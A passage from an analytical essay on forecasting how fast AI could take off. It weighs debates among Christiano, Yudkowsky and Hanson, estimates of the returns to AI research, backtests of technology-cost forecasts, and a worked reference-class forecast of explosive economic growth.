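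Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Christiano argued that human ancestors weren't selected for scientific ability, so a small change could suddenly make an ape much better at science. But AI companies try to make their systems as useful as they can, so they should find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales will soar when it opens one, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows sudden leaps in ability are possible.

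He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then found a reason to dismiss each exception. The complaint has some force, because saying "evolution was different" dismisses an awkward precedent in much the same way as saying "AI that improves AI is different".

Christiano said that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year, so Christiano, the gradualist in this debate, was describing runaway progress within about a year of the first doubling.

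He also thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

Yudkowsky expected the whole transition to be quicker, perhaps with only a month or an hour between mediocre and great self-improvement. Astral Codex Ten objects that this requires a strange gap in the technology. AI would have to help researchers a little, then bring no further benefit through a long stretch of improvement, then become superintelligent. After a long record of gradual progress, the claim that a huge jump is coming soon needs positive evidence.

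Christiano's best criticism was that Yudkowsky couldn't claim past surprises as victories without saying in advance what would happen. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach revenue of something under \$10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he himself had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. His view might still be correct, but neither outcome would support it, because it allows for both.

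### AI Impacts on the arguments for a jump

AI Impacts reviewed a longer list of arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). Besides human evolution and self-improvement, the list includes the chance of finding a single powerful algorithm, the ease of running many copies of a finished AI, and thresholds below which a system is worth little. None of them convinced AI Impacts that a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are rare, though it considered the question open.

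AI Impacts responded to the self-improvement argument by pointing out that the world is full of feedback loops and very few become fast and strong enough to dominate everything else. This is a good answer to someone who argues only that AI has a feedback loop, but a weaker one to someone who can measure how strong the loop is.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then adds to the research workforce, but each new improvement is harder to find. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger than the second.

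Economists compare them using the *returns to research*, $r$. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, stays exponential if $r$ equals 1, and slows if $r$ is below 1.

Each doubling of the total requires twice as much work as the last. But each doubling also makes the software $2^r$ times as efficient, so the AI workforce can do $2^r$ times as much work a month. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

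| Doubling of total research | Time taken, $r = 0.7$ | Efficiency afterwards | Time taken, $r = 1.4$ | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1.6 times | 12 months | 2.6 times |
| Second | 14.8 months | 2.6 times | 9.1 months | 7 times |
| Third | 18.2 months | 4.3 times | 6.9 months | 18 times |
| Fourth | 22.4 months | 7 times | 5.2 months | 49 times |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 11 times | 4.0 months | 128 times |

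With returns of 0.7, software still becomes 11 times as efficient, but it takes almost eight years. With returns of 1.4, it becomes 128 times as efficient in about three years, and the formula reaches infinity after about 50 months.

A loop that barely passes the threshold would speed up very gradually. With returns of 1.07, the fifth doubling would still take almost 10 months, and the formula would reach infinity after 21 years.

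How much weight to give Yudkowsky's comparison of AI takeoff to a nuclear chain reaction depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes. He noted that a reactor in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones differs enormously from one in which it leads to 1.001. If each starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 generations the first has almost certainly run out, while the second has about 22 million. He is right that a tiny change in a loop's strength can reverse the eventual outcome. But neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation took three months, as the longest steps in AI training can, doubling at a factor of 1.001 would take about 173 years. A fast takeoff therefore needs either a factor well above 1 or very short rounds.

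### Estimates of the returns

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of the returns with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Houlden; Erdil and colleagues; and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
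| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. These data support the idea that AI software has unusually high returns reasonably well, but they are much too imprecise to show that it passes the threshold by a wide margin.

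Tadepalli's calculation shows why the estimates vary so much. It divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 1.33 and 1.24 doublings a year, which gives returns of 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The most relevant one tracks how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and using it alone would raise the returns to 1.36. The bottom of Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth would lower them to 0.49. A forecaster who turns to the mechanism to avoid arguments about data therefore still has to choose between data sources.

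According to Tadepalli, AI must become more efficient and take over the tasks people still do, both fast enough, because the slower of the two limits the overall pace. Tasks left to people become weak links, like those in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. Without better efficiency, a fixed number of chips has to be spread more thinly as AI takes over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over research tasks by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. The result, based on the trend since 2023, is 3.45, where anything above 1 is fast enough. The slower trend since 2019 would lower it to about 2.3, so the choice of period doesn't change the conclusion here. Assumptions about task lengths matter more, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or their lengths.

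Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect disagreement in the published evidence. Efficiency growth was the largest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

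### Would researchers run out of chips?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a vastly larger workforce might spend most of its time waiting for results. This objection is serious because past estimates of the returns to research come from years in which AI companies were adding both staff and computing power, so the estimates may attribute progress to researchers when it depended on more chips.

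For example, suppose the returns are 1.4 when researchers and experiments grow together, and both matter equally:

$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{researchers} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

If only the number of researchers doubles, output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or half a doubling, so the returns to adding researchers alone are 0.7. The same historical estimate now implies that progress slows down, as in the left half of the earlier table.

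Fast-takeoff proponents can reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Both would help, although testing an idea at full size may still take a large share of a company's chips. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from researchers being unable to substitute for computing power at all to substituting for it fairly easily. Tadepalli's own model leaves the problem out because it counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so its 49% figure depends on the assumption that experiments are never the bottleneck.

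### What the companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, and that staff were running more experiments and handing over more complex tasks. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To produce this figure, staff divided the company's work on models into 378 types of task, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over.

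These are signs that the first premise could come true, but they don't measure the returns. 3.1 days of agent work would raise OpenAI's research labour by 62% if each day were worth a fifth of a person's, and by about 16% if it were worth a twentieth. Even an accurate figure for labour wouldn't show how much the software improved as a result, and OpenAI says that growth in computing power makes its trends hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and published totals but not the tasks or their ratings.

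These figures give no strong reason to revise Chan and colleagues' judgement that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion. The loop could be real and growing but still too weak to sustain itself.

### How late an acceleration could become visible

Waiting for clear evidence could leave little time to act on it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long an ideal observer would need to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In its model, improvements to AI software arrive one at a time, at random. The average wait between them stays the same during steady growth but gets shorter after each improvement during an explosion.

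Li and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' central estimates, which imply returns of 1.39, and an initial pace equivalent to software doubling every 4.5 months. Unlike a real observer, theirs sees every improvement, knows the initial pace, and knows exactly how quickly the waits would shrink in an explosion. The observer makes one decision, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until detection | Pace by then, compared with the start | Average time left |
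|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

"Time left" means the time until the model reaches infinity. If progress consists of many small steps, the observer can detect the explosion while most of that time remains. If each step doubles the software's quality, the observer needs nine steps to detect it, and by then the software is 512 times as good as at the start.

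A real observer would probably do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that someone who didn't know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 1% improvements, that would cut the average time left from 10 months to about 7.5. Someone who checks after every improvement will also get more false alarms, and so needs a stricter test.

Real improvements are also harder to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an AI system had written. A day later, the company withdrew three because of a sign error. A monitor who counts manuscripts, experiments or new models is counting possible improvements before anyone knows how many work.

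Some preparations would have to start before the acceleration does. In the version with doublings, a government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the average wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. The model begins with an average wait of 4.5 months, so a government that started then would already be too late to have that chance.

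The model could also make an explosion look nearer than it is. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents infinite growth at a finite date. With a three-month delay, growth would still eventually be fast enough to turn a hundredfold improvement into a ten-thousandfold one in about six months, and into a hundred-millionfold one six months after that. The strength of the loop also matters. When they allowed for uncertainty about the returns, a simpler version of the model took more than five years to reach infinity in 15% of the cases where it did so. They present all these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

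The calculation implies that steady growth so far is good evidence against an explosion that began long ago in small steps, but weak evidence against one that began recently or comes in large steps. Nor is a lack of visible signs evidence of a hidden explosion, because growth would also look steady if no explosion were coming. Company records on research returns could help, since they might show the loop getting stronger before the overall trend changes.

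### How far the mechanism should move the forecast

A sensible rule is to keep the base rate for the case in which the mechanism fails. If $q$ is the chance that all the premises hold, $f$ the chance of a fast takeoff if they do, and $b$ the base rate, then

$$P(\text{fast}) = qf + (1-q)b$$

Suppose a forecaster has a base rate of 5% and gives the five premises chances of 90%, 60%, 60%, 80% and 90%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 23%. If a fast takeoff is 90% likely when they all hold and 5% likely otherwise, the forecast is 25%. The mechanism has raised the forecast to five times the base rate, but the forecaster still thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely.

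By the same rule, a forecast of 90% from the same base rate would require the premises to have an average chance of about 98%, even if a fast takeoff were certain once they all held. The estimates of the returns fall far short of justifying that for the third premise, and the second is still very uncertain because of the question of experiments.

Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic by splitting the argument into more and more premises. Ten premises at 90% each give only a 35% chance that all hold, however reasonable each number looks. The forecaster should combine premises that depend on the same facts and allow for other routes to a fast takeoff, such as a sudden increase in chips or a better algorithm.

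A bigger danger is that every forecaster can claim an exception. Inventors and investors often believe that their technology has some new mechanism, and they are usually sincere. Suppose that 5 of 100 technologies made a large jump, and that enthusiasts had claimed a new mechanism for 40 of the 100, including 4 of the 5 that jumped. Only 10% of the technologies with such a claim jumped, so hearing the claim should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a jump from 5% to 10%. A higher estimate requires evidence that this mechanism is stronger than the other 39.

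People who expect slow takeoff claim exceptions too. They may set aside human evolution because natural selection was selecting for other things, nuclear weapons because the physics was new, and recent AI progress because companies can raise spending that quickly only once. Each explanation may be right, but someone who uses all three removes most of the fast cases from the record without measuring anything.

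Forecasters on either side can make a claimed exception to the historical record easier to check by naming in advance a measurable result that would change their forecast. Someone who expects an explosion could agree to move back towards the base rate if better data put the returns to AI research clearly below 1, or if extra AI researchers achieved little without extra chips. Someone who expects steady progress could agree to abandon the old trend if returns stayed well above 1 while computing power was held constant. A forecaster who can't name any such result should stay close to the base rate.

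## Testing the choices and combining them into a forecast

The chosen measure, cases, period and curve add up to a forecasting rule, and a forecaster can check how that rule would have done in the past. In a *backtest*, the forecaster pretends to be at an earlier date and forecasts years that have since happened. For a rule about the price of solar panels, the steps are:

1. Pick a past year, such as 1990, and hide all later prices.
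2. Fit the rule to the prices up to 1990.
3. Forecast the price in 1991, 1992 and so on.
4. Divide each forecast by the actual price, so that 2 means the forecast was double the true figure.
5. Move the starting year to 1991 and repeat, then do the same for other products.

### Backtests on the cost of technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of data. Under the general form of *Moore's law*, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year. Under *Wright's law*, it falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind.

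The two rules did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost also falls by 20% every three years. Nobody can then tell from the record whether time or production is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found similar accuracy across 51 products, even though its Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

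This near-tie matters for takeoff because the two laws' predictions would differ if production suddenly grew faster. Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster too, while Moore's law would predict no change in how fast they fall. Yudkowsky raised the same question about transistor counts, with research effort in place of production. Nagy and colleagues say their database can't settle it because it lacks cases in which production doesn't grow exponentially. A trend with an excellent record can therefore be of very little use for predicting what happens when the effort behind it jumps.

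One rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A growth curve for AI chosen for its close fit to past data could fail in the same way.

Errors also grew as forecasts reached further ahead. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rose by about 2.5% for each additional year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the expected error grew from about twofold to about fivefold.

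Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took most of their data from the same database, so their backtest is not fully independent. Their rule extends a straight line from the latest cost. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, and the forecaster uses the last $m$ yearly changes, the forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \tau\,\frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

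If yearly changes vary randomly around a constant trend with standard deviation $K$, the typical error in the logarithm is

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term under the root comes from future surprises, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true trend. The second comes from estimating the trend from only $m$ changes, and it dominates in forecasts far into the future. For a technology whose yearly changes vary by about 10%, the formula gives these typical forecast errors.

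| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 times | 1.11 times |
| 5 | 1.37 times | 1.29 times |
| 10 | 1.73 times | 1.50 times |
| 20 | 2.72 times | 1.96 times |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, probably because good years tended to follow good years. Errors that large would raise the typical miss at ten years from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of about 2.2. Once they allowed for this pattern of good years, errors grew much as they expected as the forecasts looked further ahead.

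### What the backtests say about the period

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts based on 4 to 16 yearly changes, and errors fell as the period grew. The result was similar with up to 35 changes, although only five technologies had records that long. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make older data misleading on average.

The backtest seems to favour METR's long-run doubling time over the faster one since 2024, yet the faster one has forecast better so far. Both findings can hold, because a rule that works best across dozens of technologies can still fail for one whose trend has broken. The backtest makes a long period the sensible default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a break. But it did not include periods as short as the faster AI trend, which covers about two years.

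Technologies that improved faster were also harder to forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's fit, yearly changes vary by about 10% for a technology whose cost falls 10% a year, and by about 55% for one whose cost halves every year. For a forecast three years ahead based on five yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.2 for the slow technology and 3.3 for the fast one. The fastest of the 53 technologies in the final sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. METR's time horizons have doubled faster than that even on the long-run trend, so forecast errors for solar panels and chemicals probably understate the uncertainty about AI.

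The backtests found errors in both directions. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than the rule predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from both experts and trend rules underestimated how fast costs would fall. A forecaster therefore has no good reason to adjust every trend in the same direction.

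### Do the databases favour successful technologies?

Two studies of technology costs left out technologies that were abandoned early or did not clearly improve. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded any invention that companies abandoned after four years. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not clearly show improvement. The 13 included crude oil, ethanol from Brazil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

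They made this cut using each technology's whole record, which someone forecasting halfway through would not have had. Their backtest therefore measures how well a forecaster can predict the cost of a technology that is already known to improve. They got similar results when they repeated the test on random halves of the 53 technologies, but this doesn't show whether the selection affected the results, because every technology in each half had passed the same cut.

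Predicting which technologies will succeed is a different and harder task. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* forecast breakthrough technologies poorly. AI has already improved for years, so survivorship bias matters less when forecasting its next few years than when forecasting the future of an untried invention. But the databases may also leave out technologies that arrive abruptly, because these have no long record beforehand, and fast-takeoff proponents care most about those cases.

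### Hanson and Yudkowsky fifteen years on

About fifteen years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, one reader searched its 700 pages for predictions that later events could test and found four fairly clear ones.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a vast hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Language models far outperform it |
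| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | AI is far ahead |
| Will AI projects converge on similar designs and share improvements? | Yes | Very little | Most leading systems use the same basic design |
| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Computing power, along with accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Progress has needed enormous computing power |

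The reader gave the first two to Yudkowsky and the last two to Hanson, and put Hanson slightly ahead overall because the question about computing power seemed the most important. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

Others judged the debate differently. One thought Yudkowsky was right that AIs would struggle to exchange what they had learned, since developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. There was no agreement on whether AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games, which supports Yudkowsky's view, while Hanson can point to language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing.

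Four questions are far too few to rank two forecasters, particularly when chosen after the event. They still count against any claim that the debate vindicated one side, but none of them tested how long takeoff lasts.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the longest task, measured by how long a human would take, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

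On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which almost reached the year-end forecasts with more than seven months to go. The median expert had forecast a rise from 1.5 hours at the survey's launch to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. The panel could have avoided most of this error by giving more weight to recent data.

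Forecasters had underestimated AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Both questions were about specific tests, so neither case shows that the panel will be wrong about everything.

The panel's longer forecasts can't yet be scored. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. Panellists therefore had to predict the panel's own verdict as well as the technology.

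### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

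| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | \$18 billion | About \$20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of \$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Anyone quoting the overall grade of 65% should know that it depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged within each category first. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and the median of the 15 is 84%. AI Futures Project thinks these are worse indicators because computing power would count for nearly half the score, which seems fair.

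Another problem is that the low grade for AI's *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from a correction to the starting level and less from slow growth afterwards. A member of AI Futures explained this in a discussion at Second Thoughts. After AI 2027 came out, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and AI Futures then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025.

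The scores are useful, but AI Futures chose the measures and evaluated its own work. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting lacks independent checks on influential models and has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate those models.

All of this concerns progress before takeoff. AI Futures calculated that if events kept running at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half instead of one year. This assumes that slower progress before AI automates research means proportionately slower progress afterwards. That might be wrong in either direction, since a company could reach automated coding late and then speed up sharply, or reach it early and run short of chips.

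Forecasts about that later stage exist. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), FRI asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI achieved various hypothetical results. Nobody can score their answers until AI achieves those results. A good record of forecasting benchmarks and revenue is some evidence that a forecaster understands AI, but weak evidence that they can predict a stage no one has seen.

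### A worked forecast from three classes

Suppose the question is whether world output will grow by 30% or more in at least one calendar year from 2027 to 2043. Three reference classes are relevant.

The first is the long-run acceleration of the world economy. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of growth that fast by 2043.

The second is the industrial era. The question covers 17 years, and the years from 1820 to 2019 contain 11 complete stretches of that length, none with a 30% year. A plain frequency would be 0%, which would treat such growth as impossible. *Laplace's rule* avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

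$$\frac{0+1}{11+2} \approx 8\%$$

The length of the stretches hardly matters, since applying the rule year by year also gives 8%.

The third class is AI Impacts' set of technical records, where clear jumps equal to about a century of progress at the earlier rate occurred at about 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 17 years. This class fits the question least well, because a technical jump might not affect the economy much, and the economy might speed up without one.

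| Reference class | Chance | Weight (judgement) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run world growth | 50% | 20% | 10.0 points |
| Industrial era | 8% | 60% | 4.6 points |
| Technical records | 2% | 20% | 0.3 points |
| **Combined** | | **100%** | **15%** |

The weights have to come from judgement. The industrial era has the most weight because it has good data on the right quantity. The long-run curve has less because it implied about twice the actual growth in 2019. In the next table, one thing changes at a time, and the remaining weights are rescaled whenever a class is dropped.

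| Change | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| Drop long-run world growth | 6% |
| Drop the industrial era | 26% |
| Drop technical records | 18% |
| Fit Roodman's curve without the years after 2000 | 24% |
| Fit it from 1 million BC, using every year after 1950 | 6% |
| Count the industrial era only from 1950 | 20% |
| Count technical jumps per data point, with one point a year | 19% |

For each of the two changes to Roodman's curve, the calculation shifts his dates by as much as the change moved his median date for infinite output, and keeps the spread the same. The chance from that reference class alone then changes from 50% to about 97% with one change and about 6% with the other. The combined forecast is 15%, with a range from 6% to 26% across defensible choices.

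Under Laplace's rule, starting the industrial era in 1950 raises the chance of 30% growth in the next stretch from 8% to 17%. Growth was nowhere near 30% in either period, but the later start leaves only four stretches to count instead of eleven, and a shorter record should make a forecaster less certain that such growth won't happen.

Someone who adjusts separately for AI that does its own research should start from the 6%. Roodman's curve already assumes a feedback between output and technology, so combining it with that adjustment would count much the same argument twice.

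The outcome in 2043 will barely test the forecast. If growth never reaches 30%, a forecast that gave it a 15% chance will look good, but so will one that gave it 2%. The forecaster should also write down predictions that can be checked sooner, though most of them will test progress before takeoff.

### Four questions for a takeoff argument

Someone who reads an argument about takeoff, instead of making one, usually can't rerun the calculations. Four questions catch most of the problems.

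1. Who chose the cases, and when? A list that someone wrote before knowing the outcomes is much stronger evidence than one they wrote afterwards.
2. What is the denominator? "Three technologies exploded" means little without the number that could have.
3. Does the result survive other periods? If moving the start date by a few years reverses the conclusion, the argument needs an independent reason for the date.
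4. Would its author have accepted the same rule if it had given the opposite answer? A forecaster who trusts long trends only when they point to acceleration is relying on something other than the trends.

An argument that fails one of these tests can still have a true conclusion, but if it fails several, its historical evidence gives readers little reason to change their views.

### Applying them to AI Futures' forecast

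AI Futures expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The hypothetical example below, in which the first doubling takes four months, shows how much the rate of shortening matters.

| Time for each doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 40 months | 80 months |
| 5% less than the last | 32 months | 51 months |
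| 10% less | 26 months | 35 months |
| 15% less | 21 months | 26 months |

A horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 20 years of full-time work after 10 doublings. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, instead of the same time, the total time falls by nearly half for 10 doublings and by about two-thirds for 20.

The forecast does fairly well on the first question. METR chose the tasks and the models, and AI Futures published dated predictions before the results came in. But AI Futures chose the curve, mainly on the argument that time horizons must eventually become infinite. That argument gives almost no indication of when doubling times start to shorten.

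The denominator is weak because the data come from a single series. A better test, which nobody has properly done, would count how many quantities have seemed to grow faster than exponentially and how many of them sustained that growth. World population and the size of British warships did not sustain it. Computing hardware is a better precedent, since Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that it improved faster than exponentially over long stretches.

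The data are of little help in choosing a period. The speed-up after 2024 is consistent with doubling times that shorten gradually, but also with a single break followed by steady growth. METR's latest doubling time is no shorter than its estimate for the period since 2024, although the two estimates use different tasks.

Critics have also found faults in the execution. AI Futures Project admits that its original graph of time horizons contained an error. In early 2026, horizons were growing at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the model itself. The takeoff forecast also relies heavily on estimates of uplift. One reader objected that these rest on very little measured data, and AI Futures Project agreed that it badly needed better estimates.

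AI Futures does best on the fourth question. Its members moved their timelines later during 2025 as results fell short of the scenario, which shows that they accept unwelcome answers. They also named results to watch. At AI 2027's pace, their original model predicts that AI will complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three work weeks, with 80% success by the end of 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50% success was about 40 hours. The horizon at 80% success is always shorter, so it would have to more than triple in four months to reach 120 hours. A miss would count against AI 2027's pace, but much less against AI Futures' later forecasts, which are slower.

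### Applying them to AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. AI Futures published a long reply, and readers of the reply then criticized in detail the evidence on both sides.

Both sides chose their examples knowing the outcomes. The argument for slow spread uses settings where mistakes can do serious harm and rules are strict. One reader complained that anyone who looks only at crime prediction, health insurance and medical devices will naturally conclude that nobody is adopting AI. The other side's reply used chatbots, which anyone can try for free, and compared ChatGPT's growth with that of other recent products such as Netflix.

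Readers also objected to the reply's denominators. The reply cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but one reader pointed out that the study covered only doctors who already used language models. If 30% of all doctors used them, the share of all doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions would be about 23%. Another reader objected to counting users instead of their share of a growing population. AI Futures Project answered that its chart covered only about twenty years, too short a time for population growth to matter much, which seems right.

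A further dispute concerned how far AI can improve. The reply pointed out that cleverer people have repeatedly surpassed past geniuses. A reader answered that the greatest thinkers of Aristotle's time, when about 50 million people were alive, seem roughly equal to the greatest of today's 8 billion, which suggests a ceiling. But we would expect nearly the same thing from a bell curve with no ceiling, because the cleverest of 50 million people would be about 5.5 standard deviations above average and the cleverest of 8 billion about 6.3. The similarity of past geniuses is therefore poor evidence for either side, and we can't use human geniuses as a reference class to predict where AI will level off.

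If spread means how many people use a product, the conclusion that AI is spreading quickly holds up fairly well when the comparison period changes. Adding older technologies would make AI look even faster, since the wheel took thousands of years to spread. The result changes if spread means handing control of important processes to AI. One reader noted that he still had to sign papers in pen and fax them, forty years after the same people had begun using email for much of their business. The two sides disagree partly because they define spread differently, and each has good evidence for the definition it prefers.

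Each side could also explain away a bad result. If hospitals adopted AI quickly, defenders of the essay could say that doctors were only asking it for advice. If hospitals adopted it slowly, AI Futures could say that regulation was holding back a technology that was ready. A fair test would need a measure chosen beforehand, such as the share of prescriptions that AI systems in a named country issue without a doctor's approval by 2030. Slow adoption would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how AI spreads, but it would not show that AI research was slow, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals.
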